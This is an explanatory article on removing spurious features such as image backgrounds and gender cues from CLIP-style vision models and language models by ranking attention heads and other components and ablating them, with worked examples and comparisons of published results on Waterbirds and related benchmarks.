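# Removing spurious features from vision and language models by ablating ranked components, and what else breaks

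## Spurious features, model components and the case for ablation

A model trained to label examples will use anything in the input that helps it predict the training labels, including things that have little to do with the task. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual example of cows and camels. People mostly photograph cows in barns or green pasture and camels in deserts, so a model can tell the two apart quite well from the background, but will then get a cow on sand wrong. The background is a spurious feature, a property of the input that predicts the label in the data but is not a reason for it.

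One remedy, called ablation, is to find the parts of the trained model that carry the spurious feature and switch them off. Much of its appeal is that it usually needs no retraining. Whether it works depends on how models store and use such features.

### What makes a feature spurious

Researchers mean different things by "not a reason for it." In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal, because it arose by chance or because some third thing drives both sides. For birds and their backgrounds, the third thing is the bird itself, whose characteristics cause both the surroundings and the label (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) found a causal definition in only 12 of the 287 machine-learning papers they reviewed. Far more often, researchers asked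 whether the correlation would hold on new data (126 papers) or whether the feature was relevant to the task (104). Others asked whether using the feature does harm (80) or whether a human would use it (53).

These tests can disagree. Tides and night-time light both depend on the moon and neither causes the other, but Bell and Wang note that a model could predict tides fairly well from the light. Similarly, ducks are on water more often than woodpeckers are, so a model that uses the background has an advantage on ordinary photographs. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that linear regression has a trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and test loss, so reliance can improve performance on data that resemble the training data. The same feature can still hurt performance in a different deployment.

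A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as gender or race, that should not change the model's answer, even if its correlation with the label continues to hold. Amazon's résumé-screening tool ranked women lower because most of the résumés in its training data came from men, and this would have been just as unacceptable if that pattern had never changed. A protected attribute can also behave like an ordinary spurious feature, as gender does in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces that researchers often use to study hair-colour classifiers, where 95% of the blond people are women. When an ablation lowers accuracy on typical data, the drop is simply a loss if the ablation removed a useful background cue, but it may be acceptable if the ablation removed a protected attribute.

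### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Much of the evidence on images comes from one artificial dataset. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They counted seabirds and waterfowl as "waterbirds" and everything else as "landbirds". The water backgrounds were ocean or lake and the land backgrounds were bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set 95% of each kind of bird sits on its matching background. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) gives the sizes of the four resulting groups:

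| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A model that classified these 4,795 images by background alone would be right on 4,555 of them, or 95%, but wrong on every image in the two small groups. Average accuracy doesn't reveal this failure, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between land and water in the test set to measure the rare combinations properly. A standard image classifier (a ResNet-50) scored 97.3% on average, with the groups weighted as in the training data, and 60.0% on its worst group. The gap was wider on CelebA, at 94.8% and 41.1%.

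A high score on Waterbirds is weaker evidence of general robustness than it looks. The benchmark's smallest training group has only 56 images, and some of the original labels were wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests on a corrected version as well. It also finds that most methods lose a good deal of worst-group accuracy when the mix of species in the minority group changes.

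The established remedies for spurious features change how a model is trained. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted for large networks, minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 91.4%. But it requires retraining and a background label for every training image, whereas ablation is a way to repair a model that has already been trained.

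### The output of a transformer as a sum

A component is a part of a model that an experimenter can switch off separately. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) lets the experimenter choose how finely to divide the model, so a component may be a convolution filter, an attention head or a single row of a weight matrix. The paper counts 22,720 filters in a ResNet-50.

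In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models and many image models, the division is especially convenient. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image) and keeps a vector for each. Every layer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each token by itself. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that these parts only ever add to the vector. The running total, which they call the residual stream, is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far, and the heads within a layer work in parallel, each adding its own piece. At the end:

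final vector = embedding + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs

The model then rescales this vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get its scores. The rescaling is the only step that is not linear, because the scale depends on the whole vector. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) holds the scale at the value it took on the actual run, which makes the scores linear in the layer outputs. Each score is then the sum of one number per component, plus one for the embedding.

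Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, apply the same idea to CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into one vector space. To classify a bird, CLIP compares the image's vector with the vectors for two captions, one naming a waterbird and one a landbird, and picks the closer. The comparison is an inner product divided by the vectors' lengths. Dividing by the image vector's length scales both results equally, so it doesn't affect which caption is closer. Subtracting the landbird result from the waterbird result gives each head a signed number, called its direct contribution, which is positive if the head's output favours "waterbird" and negative if it favours "landbird".

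Because the terms are added together, if a single head supplies the evidence from the background, one can delete its term without changing the others. Convolutional networks don't allow this, because they pass their intermediate results through further non-linear functions, so one has to ablate a component and measure the effect.

### Ways of switching a component off

Write *a(x)* for a component's output on input *x*. Three replacements are common, and Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set them out precisely:

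- Zero ablation replaces *a(x)* with 0.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the average of *a* over a dataset, taken separately for each token position.
- Resample ablation replaces it with *a(x′)*, the output on another input drawn at random.

Pruning is ablation made permanent, by setting the component's weights to zero or deleting them.

Zero ablation is arbitrary because a head may add roughly the same vector on every input, and the later layers learned to work with that vector present. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, prefer mean and resample ablation because these remove what varies across the dataset and keep what is constant. This works for removing a spurious feature, provided the feature varies in the dataset. If a location head's output were averaged over photographs taken only on land, the ablated head would still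 add "land" to every image.

The practical evidence is mixed. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation harsher than mean ablation in a transformer, because more components had to stay switched on to maintain performance. In convolutional networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zero ablation did significantly less damage than mean ablation. No version of ablation takes the component out of the computation. As Shah and colleagues remark, the rest of the network still receives a value from it, but an unusual one.

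A second choice is whether to let later components respond to the ablation. They take the running total as their input, so altering one head can alter everything after it. McGrath and colleagues call the resulting change in the output the direct effect if every other component keeps its original value, and the total effect if everything downstream recomputes. In the 7-billion-parameter language model they studied, the two measures disagreed in most layers, partly because later layers offset the ablation (self-repair).

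Experiments described as ablation differ in whether later layers receive the changed output. Gandelsman and colleagues replace only a head's direct contribution to the final sum, so later layers still receive the head's original output. Pruning a head changes the input to every later layer. A result for one kind of ablation may therefore not hold for the other.

### An invented example

In this example with made-up numbers, a CLIP-like model has one head that responds to the bird's shape and one that responds to the location, with everything else grouped as "the rest". The model answers "waterbird" if the contributions add up to a positive total. The ablation replaces the location head's direct contribution with its dataset mean, here −0.3.

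| Image | Shape head | Location head | Rest | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 1.5 | −1.9 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| Hard-to-see waterbird on water | −0.5 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.4 | −0.6 |

In the first image, the bird's shape is clear, but the forest behind it outweighs the shape and the model outputs "landbird". Ablating the location head sets its contribution to −0.3, which brings the total to 1.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.4 and corrects the output. In the second image, the bird is small or half hidden and its shape weakly favors "landbird", so the model was right only because of the water in the background. The same ablation gives −0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = −0.6, which makes the output wrong.

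The mean also adds the same amount to every image's total, and that amount depends on the dataset used to compute it. If this head gave exactly −1.9 on every land background and 1.7 on every water background, its mean would be about −0.97 over the Waterbirds training set, where about 74% of backgrounds are land, and −0.1 over an evenly split set. The two answers above are the same with either mean, but the choice could change the answer for a bird whose total is near zero.

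Whether the trade is good depends on the measure. Suppose the ablation raises accuracy on waterbirds on land by 30 percentage points and lowers it on waterbirds on water by 2. Weighted by each group's share of the training set, the gain adds 0.35 points to average accuracy and the loss subtracts 0.44. Average accuracy therefore falls slightly, while worst-group accuracy may rise substantially.

### The argument for ablation

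In practice nobody hands the experimenter a labelled location head. The usual procedure gives each component a ranking score, meant to reflect how much it carries the spurious feature, and ablates the components at the top of the list. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. The ranking finds the components that carry the feature.
2. Those components do little else.
3. The remaining components do not compensate.
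4. Later training does not restore the feature.

If all four premises hold, ablating the top-ranked components permanently stops the model from relying on the feature, with little damage to its other abilities. The first and third premises support the claim that the reliance stops, the second that the damage is small, and the fourth that the repair lasts. Each premise is empirical and can hold in one model but fail in another. The following sections test all four.

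Some evidence supports the argument. Gandelsman and colleagues raised the worst-group accuracy of one CLIP model on Waterbirds from 47.7% to 72.9% by ablating heads that respond to location, without further training.

There is also reason for doubt, especially about the second premise. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ranked the attention heads and MLP blocks of five language models by their importance to each of six tasks, then ablated the top-ranked set for one task and measured the damage to the others. Under one ranking method, ablating a task's own set hurt that task only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's set did; under a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. Much of these sets consisted of whole MLP blocks, which plausibly serve every task, so the finding is weaker evidence against ablating only a few late attention heads. Darbinyan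 and colleagues found a related problem in image models. They used masks showing exactly which pixels belonged to the bird to identify the 100 most bird-focused of a ResNet-50's 2,048 output neurons, but keeping only those neurons raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to just 67.7%. A classifier trained on all 2,048 neurons with balanced backgrounds reached 82.9%.

The hard-to-see waterbird is a different problem, because the ablated model would misclassify it even if all four premises were true. In the example, the location head carries only location information, and no other component compensates for its removal. The model fails because the background was good evidence about that bird, and ablation removed that evidence. Someone therefore has to decide, before ranking components, whether the model will be used in places where the background is reliable evidence.

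## Ranking by direct contribution: attention heads in image models

Ablation is based on the premise that a ranking can find the components that carry the spurious feature. In CLIP, each head's direct contribution is the natural quantity to rank because it is a vector that one can compare with captions.

Gandelsman and colleagues first narrowed their search to the last four attention layers of CLIP's vision transformer, which they studied in three sizes (ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H, from smallest to largest). Replacing the direct contributions of all the MLPs with their means lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, by only 1 to 3 points. Doing the same to all the earlier attention layers also had little effect. In ViT-L, the last four layers have 64 heads in total, few enough for a person to go through.

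### Labelling heads with text

Their algorithm, TextSpan, describes each head with a short list of captions. It needs the head's direct contribution on many images and a pool of 3,498 general image descriptions, which they generated with ChatGPT. CLIP's text encoder turns each description into a vector, and the algorithm projects that vector onto the space the head's outputs span. The projection shortens any description that has little to do with what the head can output. The algorithm then picks descriptions greedily:

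1. Take the inner product of every description with the head's output on every image.
2. Pick the description whose inner products vary most across images.
3. Subtract from every output, and from every description, the part that lies along the picked description.
4. Repeat until the list is long enough.

Suppose a head's outputs on four images are (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1), and the pool has three descriptions: "beach" at (1, 0), "dusk" at (0, 1) and "beach at dusk" at (0.8, 0.6). The variances of the inner products are 9, 1 and 6.12, so the algorithm picks "beach". The subtraction leaves only the second coordinate, so the variance is now 1 for "dusk" and 0.36 for "beach at dusk", and the algorithm picks "dusk" next. Without the subtraction, the second pick would have been "beach at dusk", which mostly repeats the first.

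With 60 descriptions per head, the lists capture most of what the late heads of ViT-L contribute. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each head's output with its projection onto that head's list, and everything else with its mean, ImageNet accuracy was 72.8%, against 75.3% for the intact model. Some lists have an obvious theme. One head's top descriptions are "Urban park greenery", "cozy home interior" and "Urban subway station", and another's are all shapes. Other lists have no obvious theme, such as one from a head in the fourth-last layer that begins with a police car, Laos and an alpine chalet.

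A person reads TextSpan's lists and decides which heads relate to location, because TextSpan doesn't score heads for it. Gandelsman and colleagues marked the heads for geographical location and for type of place, ablated their direct contributions, and reclassified the Waterbirds test images. As a control, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times, and kept the best result.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Intact | Best of five random sets | Location heads ablated |
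|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| ViT-L | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 |
| ViT-H | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 |

In ViT-L, ablating ten random heads can raise worst-group accuracy by 10 points, so only about 15 of the 25 points gained by ablating location heads are clearly due to choosing those heads. In the other two models, ablating location heads beats the best random set by 5 to 6 points. The best of five random sets is a harder control to beat than their average. But the paper doesn't give the number of location heads, so the random sets may have been larger or smaller than the set of location heads.

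Why would random ablation help at all? One possibility is that it shifts the balance between the two answers. The intact ViT-L gets landbirds on water right only 47.7% of the time, and anything that pushes all images a little toward "landbird" would improve that group, whether or not it touches the background cue. The accuracies for the four groups show some of this in the largest model:

| Accuracy before → after (%) | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
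|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.1 → 80.5 | 63.5 → 81.6 | 45.6 → 57.5 | 96.1 → 94.3 |
| ViT-L | 93.1 → 92.1 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 94.8 → 94.9 |
| ViT-H | 69.8 → 62.3 | 37.2 → 43.3 | 71.0 → 87.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

Waterbirds on water lost accuracy in all three models, and landbirds on land lost some in ViT-B. For both groups, the background had been good evidence of the bird's class. In ViT-H the background mattered less after the ablation, since the accuracy gap between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land shrank from 32.6 points to 19.0. But overall accuracy on waterbirds fell slightly, from 53.5% to 52.8%, while accuracy on landbirds rose from 83.7% to about 93%, so the ablation also moved the model toward answering "landbird". The choice of replacement value could produce a shift like this, but the paper is unclear about which value it used. The text describes mean ablation,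 while the caption of one results table mentions zeroing.

### Scoring components by correlation

Reading lists by hand doesn't scale, and it forces a yes-or-no decision about heads that respond to several things. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) replaced it with a numerical score in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*. They also covered image encoders that have no text encoder, such as DINO, which learns from unlabeled images. For these, they trained one linear map per component so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's representation of the same image. A penalty keeps each map close to a rotation, which stops the training from making a minor feature of a component look like a major one.

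To score components for "location", they wrote down seven examples (sea, beach, forest, desert, city, sky and marsh), embedded them with CLIP and made the resulting directions orthogonal. Write *b₁* to *bₖ* for these directions, *c(x)* for a component's mapped contribution on image *x*, and *z(x)* for the whole representation. The ranking score is

score = average over *j* of corr( ⟨*c(x)*, *bⱼ*⟩ , ⟨*z(x)*, *bⱼ*⟩ )

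with each correlation taken over the images. A component scores high if it moves toward "sea" or "forest" on the same images on which the whole representation does. For Waterbirds, they wanted components that respond to location and not to birds, so they ordered components by the gap between the two scores and ablated the ten with the largest gap, using means over Waterbirds.

Correlation doesn't measure the size of a head's contribution. A head that adds a tiny amount of "forest", but does so exactly in proportion to the rest of the model, scores as high as the head that supplies most of it, though ablating the first would do almost nothing. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared the ordering with a second one, based on how well each component's similarity to a caption tracks CLIP's own. For location, the rank correlations were between 0.82 and 0.91 in the five encoders other than CLIP.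 The two orderings agree well, but the second also uses correlations, so it doesn't account for size either.

The ablation itself is a better test. They rebuilt Waterbirds with no stray birds in the background photographs and tried six encoders:

| Accuracy before → after (%) | Worst group | Waterbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7 → 74.4 | 92.0 → 81.4 | 94.8 → 85.7 |
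| DeiT | 73.3 → 81.5 | 98.5 → 97.1 | 99.1 → 98.0 |
| DINO | 80.0 → 91.1 | 98.5 → 94.4 | 98.2 → 95.6 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7 → 97.8 | 99.4 → 98.9 | 100.0 → 99.7 |
| Swin | 83.4 → 87.1 | 98.9 → 98.9 | 99.4 → 99.4 |
| MaxViT | 77.7 → 81.4 | 95.9 → 94.2 | 97.0 → 96.1 |

Worst-group accuracy rose in every encoder, and so did the average over the four groups. Both groups in which bird and background disagree improved everywhere. The groups in which they agree lost accuracy in every encoder but Swin, and by far the most in CLIP, where they fell by 10.6 and 9.1 points. The CLIP model here is a ViT-B, like the smallest one that Gandelsman and colleagues tested, and the comparison suggests a trade. The automatic ranking gained 24 points on the worst group where the hand-picked heads gained 12, but the hand-picked heads cost the two easy groups only 5.6 and 1.8 points. (The datasets differ slightly, so part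 of the difference may come from the cleaner backgrounds.)

Swin and MaxViT gained the least, apart from DINOv2, which had almost no room to improve. Ten components make up a smaller share of these models, since the decomposition has 134 components in Swin and 156 in MaxViT, compared with 65 in DeiT. Swin and MaxViT may also hold the same feature in more places. Balasubramanian and colleagues report no random-heads control, which is a gap given the effect of random ablation on ViT-L.

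### Comparing wrong answers with right ones

Both methods so far identify what a head responds to. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, instead looked for the heads responsible for the model's mistakes. Their method, Locate-Then-Correct, uses only images where the bird and the background point to different classes. In the other images, a bird head and a background head push the prediction toward the same class, so their effects can't be told apart.

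For each such image they compute how much every head's direct contribution favours one class over the other, then keep only the head with the largest value. Counting these over many images gives each head a share. They compute the shares separately for the images the model gets wrong and the images it gets right, and subtract:

spurious score = share among wrong answers − share among right answers

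Suppose one head ranks first in 40% of the mistakes and 10% of the correct answers. Its score is the difference, 0.3. The cut-off is one divided by the number of heads that rank first at least once. With ten such heads, the cut-off is 0.1, so this head counts as spurious. Subtracting in the opposite order finds the heads that help, which the paper calls target heads.

In ViT-L, the procedure finds a single spurious head. TextSpan's list for that head begins with dogs, "Majestic soaring birds" and "Graceful swimming fish", so someone looking for location heads would probably have skipped it. Yeo and colleagues think the head represents the association between background and bird class rather than the background itself. In ViT-B, the list for the top spurious head is full of lakes, farmland and beaches. Two reasonable rankings, both based on direct contributions, therefore choose different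 heads in ViT-L and similar heads in ViT-B.

After the search comes a second step that has nothing to do with ablation. Yeo and colleagues asked GPT-4o for visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds and turned each difference into a text direction. They then took each target head's output and added its own component along that direction, which doubles it. They call this knowledge injection. The headline results combine it with ablation, but the paper also reports the two steps separately:

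| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (%) | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| TextSpan location heads ablated | 62.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| Locate-Then-Correct, ablation only | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Locate-Then-Correct, injection only | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| Locate-Then-Correct, both | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Both steps on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |

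Most of the improvement comes from injection. Ablation alone adds 7 to 13 points to the intact model, but after injection, ablation adds only 6 points in ViT-B and less than 2 in the others. In two models, choosing heads to ablate by contrasting wrong and right answers works about as well as choosing them by reading TextSpan's lists. In ViT-L, where the contrast found only one head, it does 10 points worse. The last row differs from the random control of Gandelsman and colleagues because it involves strengthening a bird-versus-bird direction in arbitrary heads. This can do a lot of damage, so the row is weak evidence of what ablating random heads would do by itself.

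The three methods also need different information. TextSpan uses no labels from Waterbirds, but it needs a person who already suspects that the model relies on the background. Balasubramanian and colleagues' method needs a few words describing the feature and the class. Locate-Then-Correct needs two labels for each image in its search set: the correct class and whether the background matches it. The set has 240 images where the background doesn't match.

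These labels matter more in some models than in others. When Yeo and colleagues had CLIP predict the group labels, the combined method's score fell from 73.3% to 61.8% in ViT-B but rose slightly in ViT-L and ViT-H. When they ran the search on all images instead of only the conflicting ones, ViT-H lost only 2 points, but ViT-B's score fell to 15% because the method misidentified the spurious heads as target heads and strengthened them.

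### Why the same ablation gave 72.9% and 61.8%

The TextSpan row in the table above comes from another group's rerun of the 2023 experiment, which is rare in this literature. The rerun confirms that the ablation helps in all three models. The gain is nearly the same in ViT-B (12.6 points in the rerun, 11.9 in the original) and somewhat larger in ViT-H (8.4 against 6.1). The largest difference is in ViT-L, where the gain is 17.3 points in the rerun and 25.2 in the original.

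Part of the difference was present before ablation. The intact ViT-L scored 47.7% in the original and 44.5% in the rerun, and the intact ViT-H scored 37.2% and 50.3%. Both groups used OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, but that project offers several sets of weights for the same architecture. Yeo and colleagues also used captions of the form "A photo of a …", while Gandelsman and colleagues give "An image of a …" as their template. Such details can change the baseline considerably. In *SegDebias*, Wu and Cai (2025) used OpenAI's original weights and measured a worst-group accuracy of 25.8% for an intact ViT-B with the same patch size, about half of what the other papers report.

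But a 3-point difference in baseline can't explain an 11-point difference in the result. The most likely remaining cause is the hand labelling. Yeo and colleagues warn that evaluators may disagree about which lists describe a location, and neither paper lists the heads it ablated. In ViT-L, many lists mix countries and landscapes with people or objects, so two careful readers could easily choose different heads. If that is the cause, 72.9% is the result of one good selection, and someone repeating the procedure should expect a figure closer to the 60s.

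Wu and Cai's own method is a useful comparison because it removes the background's influence by editing the image rather than the heads. They segment out the bird, then adjust the rest of the picture until its CLIP similarity to both captions is equal. This raised ViT-L's worst-group accuracy from 45.3% to 71.6%, close to the best head ablation. When they gave the model only the bird region, without this adjustment, worst-group accuracy reached just 56.5%. Some of CLIP's errors on Waterbirds therefore seem to have causes other than the background, such as difficulty with the birds themselves or an unbalanced pair of captions, and ablating location heads would not fix those errors.

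### Other animals

If ablating location heads reduces reliance on backgrounds in general, it should help on other animals. Yeo and colleagues tested this on CounterAnimal, which has photographs of 45 kinds of animal in usual surroundings (polar bears on snow) and unusual ones (polar bears on grass). The model has to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They kept the heads chosen on Waterbirds or by TextSpan and measured accuracy on the unusual photographs:

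| Accuracy on hard images (%) | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 54.8 | 66.1 | 72.7 |
| TextSpan location heads ablated | 52.6 | 62.5 | 71.4 |
| Locate-Then-Correct, both steps | 55.2 | 66.3 | 73.8 |

Ablating the location heads works better than any other ablation on Waterbirds, but the benefit did not transfer. It made all three models worse on the images where the background is supposed to mislead. Those heads may carry other information that matters when there are 1,000 classes instead of two. Even an unusual background might also help a model rule out many wrong answers, since a shark is unlikely to appear on grass.

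Locate-Then-Correct avoids the loss, but its gains are small (0.4, 0.2 and 1.1 points) and include the effect of knowledge injection. Yeo and colleagues give no result for ablation alone. The injection required a likely wrong answer for each animal, which they took from the model's errors on the easy images. The paper also lists each method's gap between easy and hard images, but for a given model the gap and the hard accuracy always sum to the same number (75.9 in ViT-B). Every method's gap is therefore calculated from the intact model's accuracy on easy images. It adds no information beyond the hard accuracy, and it doesn't show how ablation affected accuracy on animals in their usual places.

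Waterbirds may be an easy case for this kind of repair. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) found that CLIP's background patches matched the relevant text more strongly than the bird patches did in all four Waterbirds groups. On CelebA, where the spurious cue is part of the person, the object patches matched more strongly than the background. A strong cue that occupies its own part of the image is probably the kind most likely to have dedicated attention heads.

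### Gender and occupation

Yeo and colleagues also applied their method to gender, using GenderBias-VL, a set of generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. They located heads on 25 occupations and tested on the other 152. Their measure of bias is the difference in accuracy between pictures of men and pictures of women. For the ten most biased occupations:

| Accuracy gap between genders (points) | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
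|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 74.0 | 54.7 | 67.7 |
| TextSpan gender heads ablated | 42.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 |
| Locate-Then-Correct, ablation only | 43.9 | 43.7 | 59.5 |
| Locate-Then-Correct, both steps | 10.0 | 18.0 | 27.4 |
| Both steps on random heads | 30.5 | 35.3 | 33.4 |

Ablation alone removes between an eighth and two fifths of the gap. Most of the combined effect again comes from injection, which helps even when the heads are random. For these occupations, ablating and injecting at random heads reduced the gap more than only ablating the heads chosen by the ranking. Averaged over all occupations, though, ablating the chosen heads left a smaller gap in every model (10.9 points against 12.2 in ViT-B, for example). So the chosen heads do contribute to the gap, but the combined result greatly overstates the effect of ablating them.

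The two ways of choosing heads agree closely here, unlike on Waterbirds. Both find heads whose lists include "A photo of a woman" or "A photo of a man". They agree even more closely on FairFace, a set of labelled faces, where Yeo and colleagues searched for phrases such as "a photo of an evil person" and measured how far the top 1,000 results leaned toward one gender. The test has no target classes, so it uses only ablation. In ViT-B the skew fell from 31.3 to 16.8, or roughly from 68% of one gender to 59%. In ViT-L it fell only from 30.1 to 26.2. Ablating TextSpan's heads gave these same scores. In ViT-H, where the skew started at just 13.3, ablating either set of heads changed it little.

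An accuracy gap can close because the disadvantaged group does better or because both groups do worse, and the gender tables don't show which happened. A similar problem arises with models that generate text. *ViD* (2026) reduces gender bias in these models by changing which tokens attend to which. One pattern it tested, with visual attention only, had an almost perfect bias score of 0.9995 out of 1 but a coverage of 9.3%. Bias scores should therefore be reported with a measure of how well the model still performs its task.

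### Adding ablation to a trained classifier

Zero-shot CLIP is a weak baseline, and someone with labelled data would normally train a classifier on top of it. Yeo and colleagues therefore tried their method with JTT ("just train twice"), which gives extra weight to the examples a model is likely to get wrong. They used JTT to train a small network on CLIP's representations, then edited CLIP's attention heads at test time without retraining the network. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.3% to 86.4% in ViT-B, from 81.6% to 89.6% in ViT-L and from 85.7% to 89.1% in ViT-H. Average accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points.

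These are the best Waterbirds results in the paper. They suggest that editing heads and training a classifier fix partly different errors, and that editing has less left to fix in the larger models. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from ablation, because this experiment again combines it with injection. Judging by the zero-shot CLIP results, ablation probably accounts for a small share of the gain in ViT-L and ViT-H.

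### Head-level work in 2026

Research on CLIP's spurious features has partly moved away from whole heads. One reason, given by Bu and Gandelsman (2025) in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, is that a model has few heads compared with the number of concepts it learns, so each head has to represent several. They divide CLIP's convolutional version more finely, into pairs of one neuron and one head, and can replace each pair's output with a single direction without lowering ImageNet accuracy. Even these pairs sometimes respond to unrelated things. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) looks for background-invariant directions in the whole representation instead of in components, which also works for a CLIP model without attention heads. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) returns to training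 and uses the four Waterbirds groups to decide what the model should unlearn.

The direct contribution is also a poor guide to where in the image a mistake comes from. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation* used it to draw heatmaps over image patches as well as to label heads. A 2026 paper, *Concept Regions Matter*, found that on Waterbirds images CLIP gets wrong, these heatmaps averaged only 0.04 on the background, against 0.16 for a method that masks groups of patches and measures the effect. A plausible reason is that earlier layers have already moved background information into the patches that show the bird, so the last layers read it from there and it counts as a direct contribution from the bird patches.

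In vision-language models that generate text, researchers now rank heads mainly to find which ones use image information. Of these studies, *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) is closest to the CLIP work. It studies when such models answer from the image and when they answer from prior expectation. It ranks heads by their direct contribution to the answer, mean-ablates the top 20, and compares the effect with that of three random sets of heads from the same layers. In Llama 3.2, 13 of the top 20 are cross-attention heads, which bring image information into the language model.

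Often the next step is to steer the heads rather than remove them. *CAST* (2026) finds heads whose output changes when the question asks for a caption, and shifts their output in that direction to reduce invented objects. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) does something similar for questions about left and right. It uses ablation only to check its ranking. Removing the top 12 heads hurt performance drastically, while removing 12 random heads did not.

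Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, varied the details of a score that ranks heads by how much they attend to the relevant part of an image. Two random halves of the same data gave top-100 lists that shared 96 to 99 heads. But reading the attention from a different part of the prompt or answer gave lists that shared a median of only 49. So a ranking can be stable across data and still depend heavily on an arbitrary choice. The two rankings of ViT-L's heads disagreed in a similar way.

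They then tested 12 sets of heads in two ways, each time against many random sets with the same number of heads per layer. When they stopped the heads from attending to the image, the two best sets lay 17 to 19 standard deviations above 250 random ones. In the steering test, no chosen set steered the answer better than its random counterparts, whose scores ranged from −0.34 to +0.84. With a range that wide, comparing against a single random set could make almost any ranking look good or bad.

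*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) recommends similar controls for language models, with 1,000 random draws and separate data for choosing and testing heads. Huang also found that people often try to ablate a head by overwriting a slice of the attention layer's final output. This is a programming error, because the layer has already mixed the heads together by then. The CLIP methods avoid it by computing each head's contribution through its own output weights.

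Kadir and Sonntag's way of counting applies to the original CLIP result. If a chosen set beats all *R* random sets, its p-value is at least 1/(*R* + 1), which is 1/6 for five random sets, so one model's result is weak evidence that the choice of heads mattered. The location heads came first in all three models, which would happen by luck about once in 216 times if the chosen and random sets were otherwise comparable. That is reasonable evidence for TextSpan's selection on Waterbirds, subject to the doubt about matching. The corresponding Waterbirds experiment is missing for the correlation score and for Locate-Then-Correct's ablation step.

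## Ranking by measured effect: regression and search over ablations

Components can also be ranked by ablating them and measuring each one's total effect on the output, rather than by direct contribution. The two rankings can differ greatly. *reward-lens* (2026) compared them on the 64 attention and MLP blocks of language models trained to score answers. Disrupting the late MLP blocks with the largest direct contributions barely changed the score, while the early blocks with the largest measured effects had unremarkable direct contributions. In convolutional networks, components can only be ranked by measured effect.

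The simplest way to measure effects is to ablate one component at a time. But a repair ablates dozens or hundreds of components together, and their joint effect may not equal the sum of their separate effects. COAR and Attention Pruning ablate components in sets.

### Scores from random ablations

Shah and colleagues call their method COAR, for "component attribution via regression". For a single image, it works as follows:

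1. Choose a random 5% of the components and set their weights to zero.
2. Run the image through the ablated model and record the correct-class margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The margin is positive when the model is right.
3. Repeat with many other random sets.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from which components were left on.

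The fitted model is

predicted margin = *b* + sum of *wᵢ* over the components left on

where *b* is a constant and *wᵢ* is the score of component *i* for this image. A positive score means the component helps the model get the image right. If the score is −0.4, ablating the component should raise the margin by 0.4.

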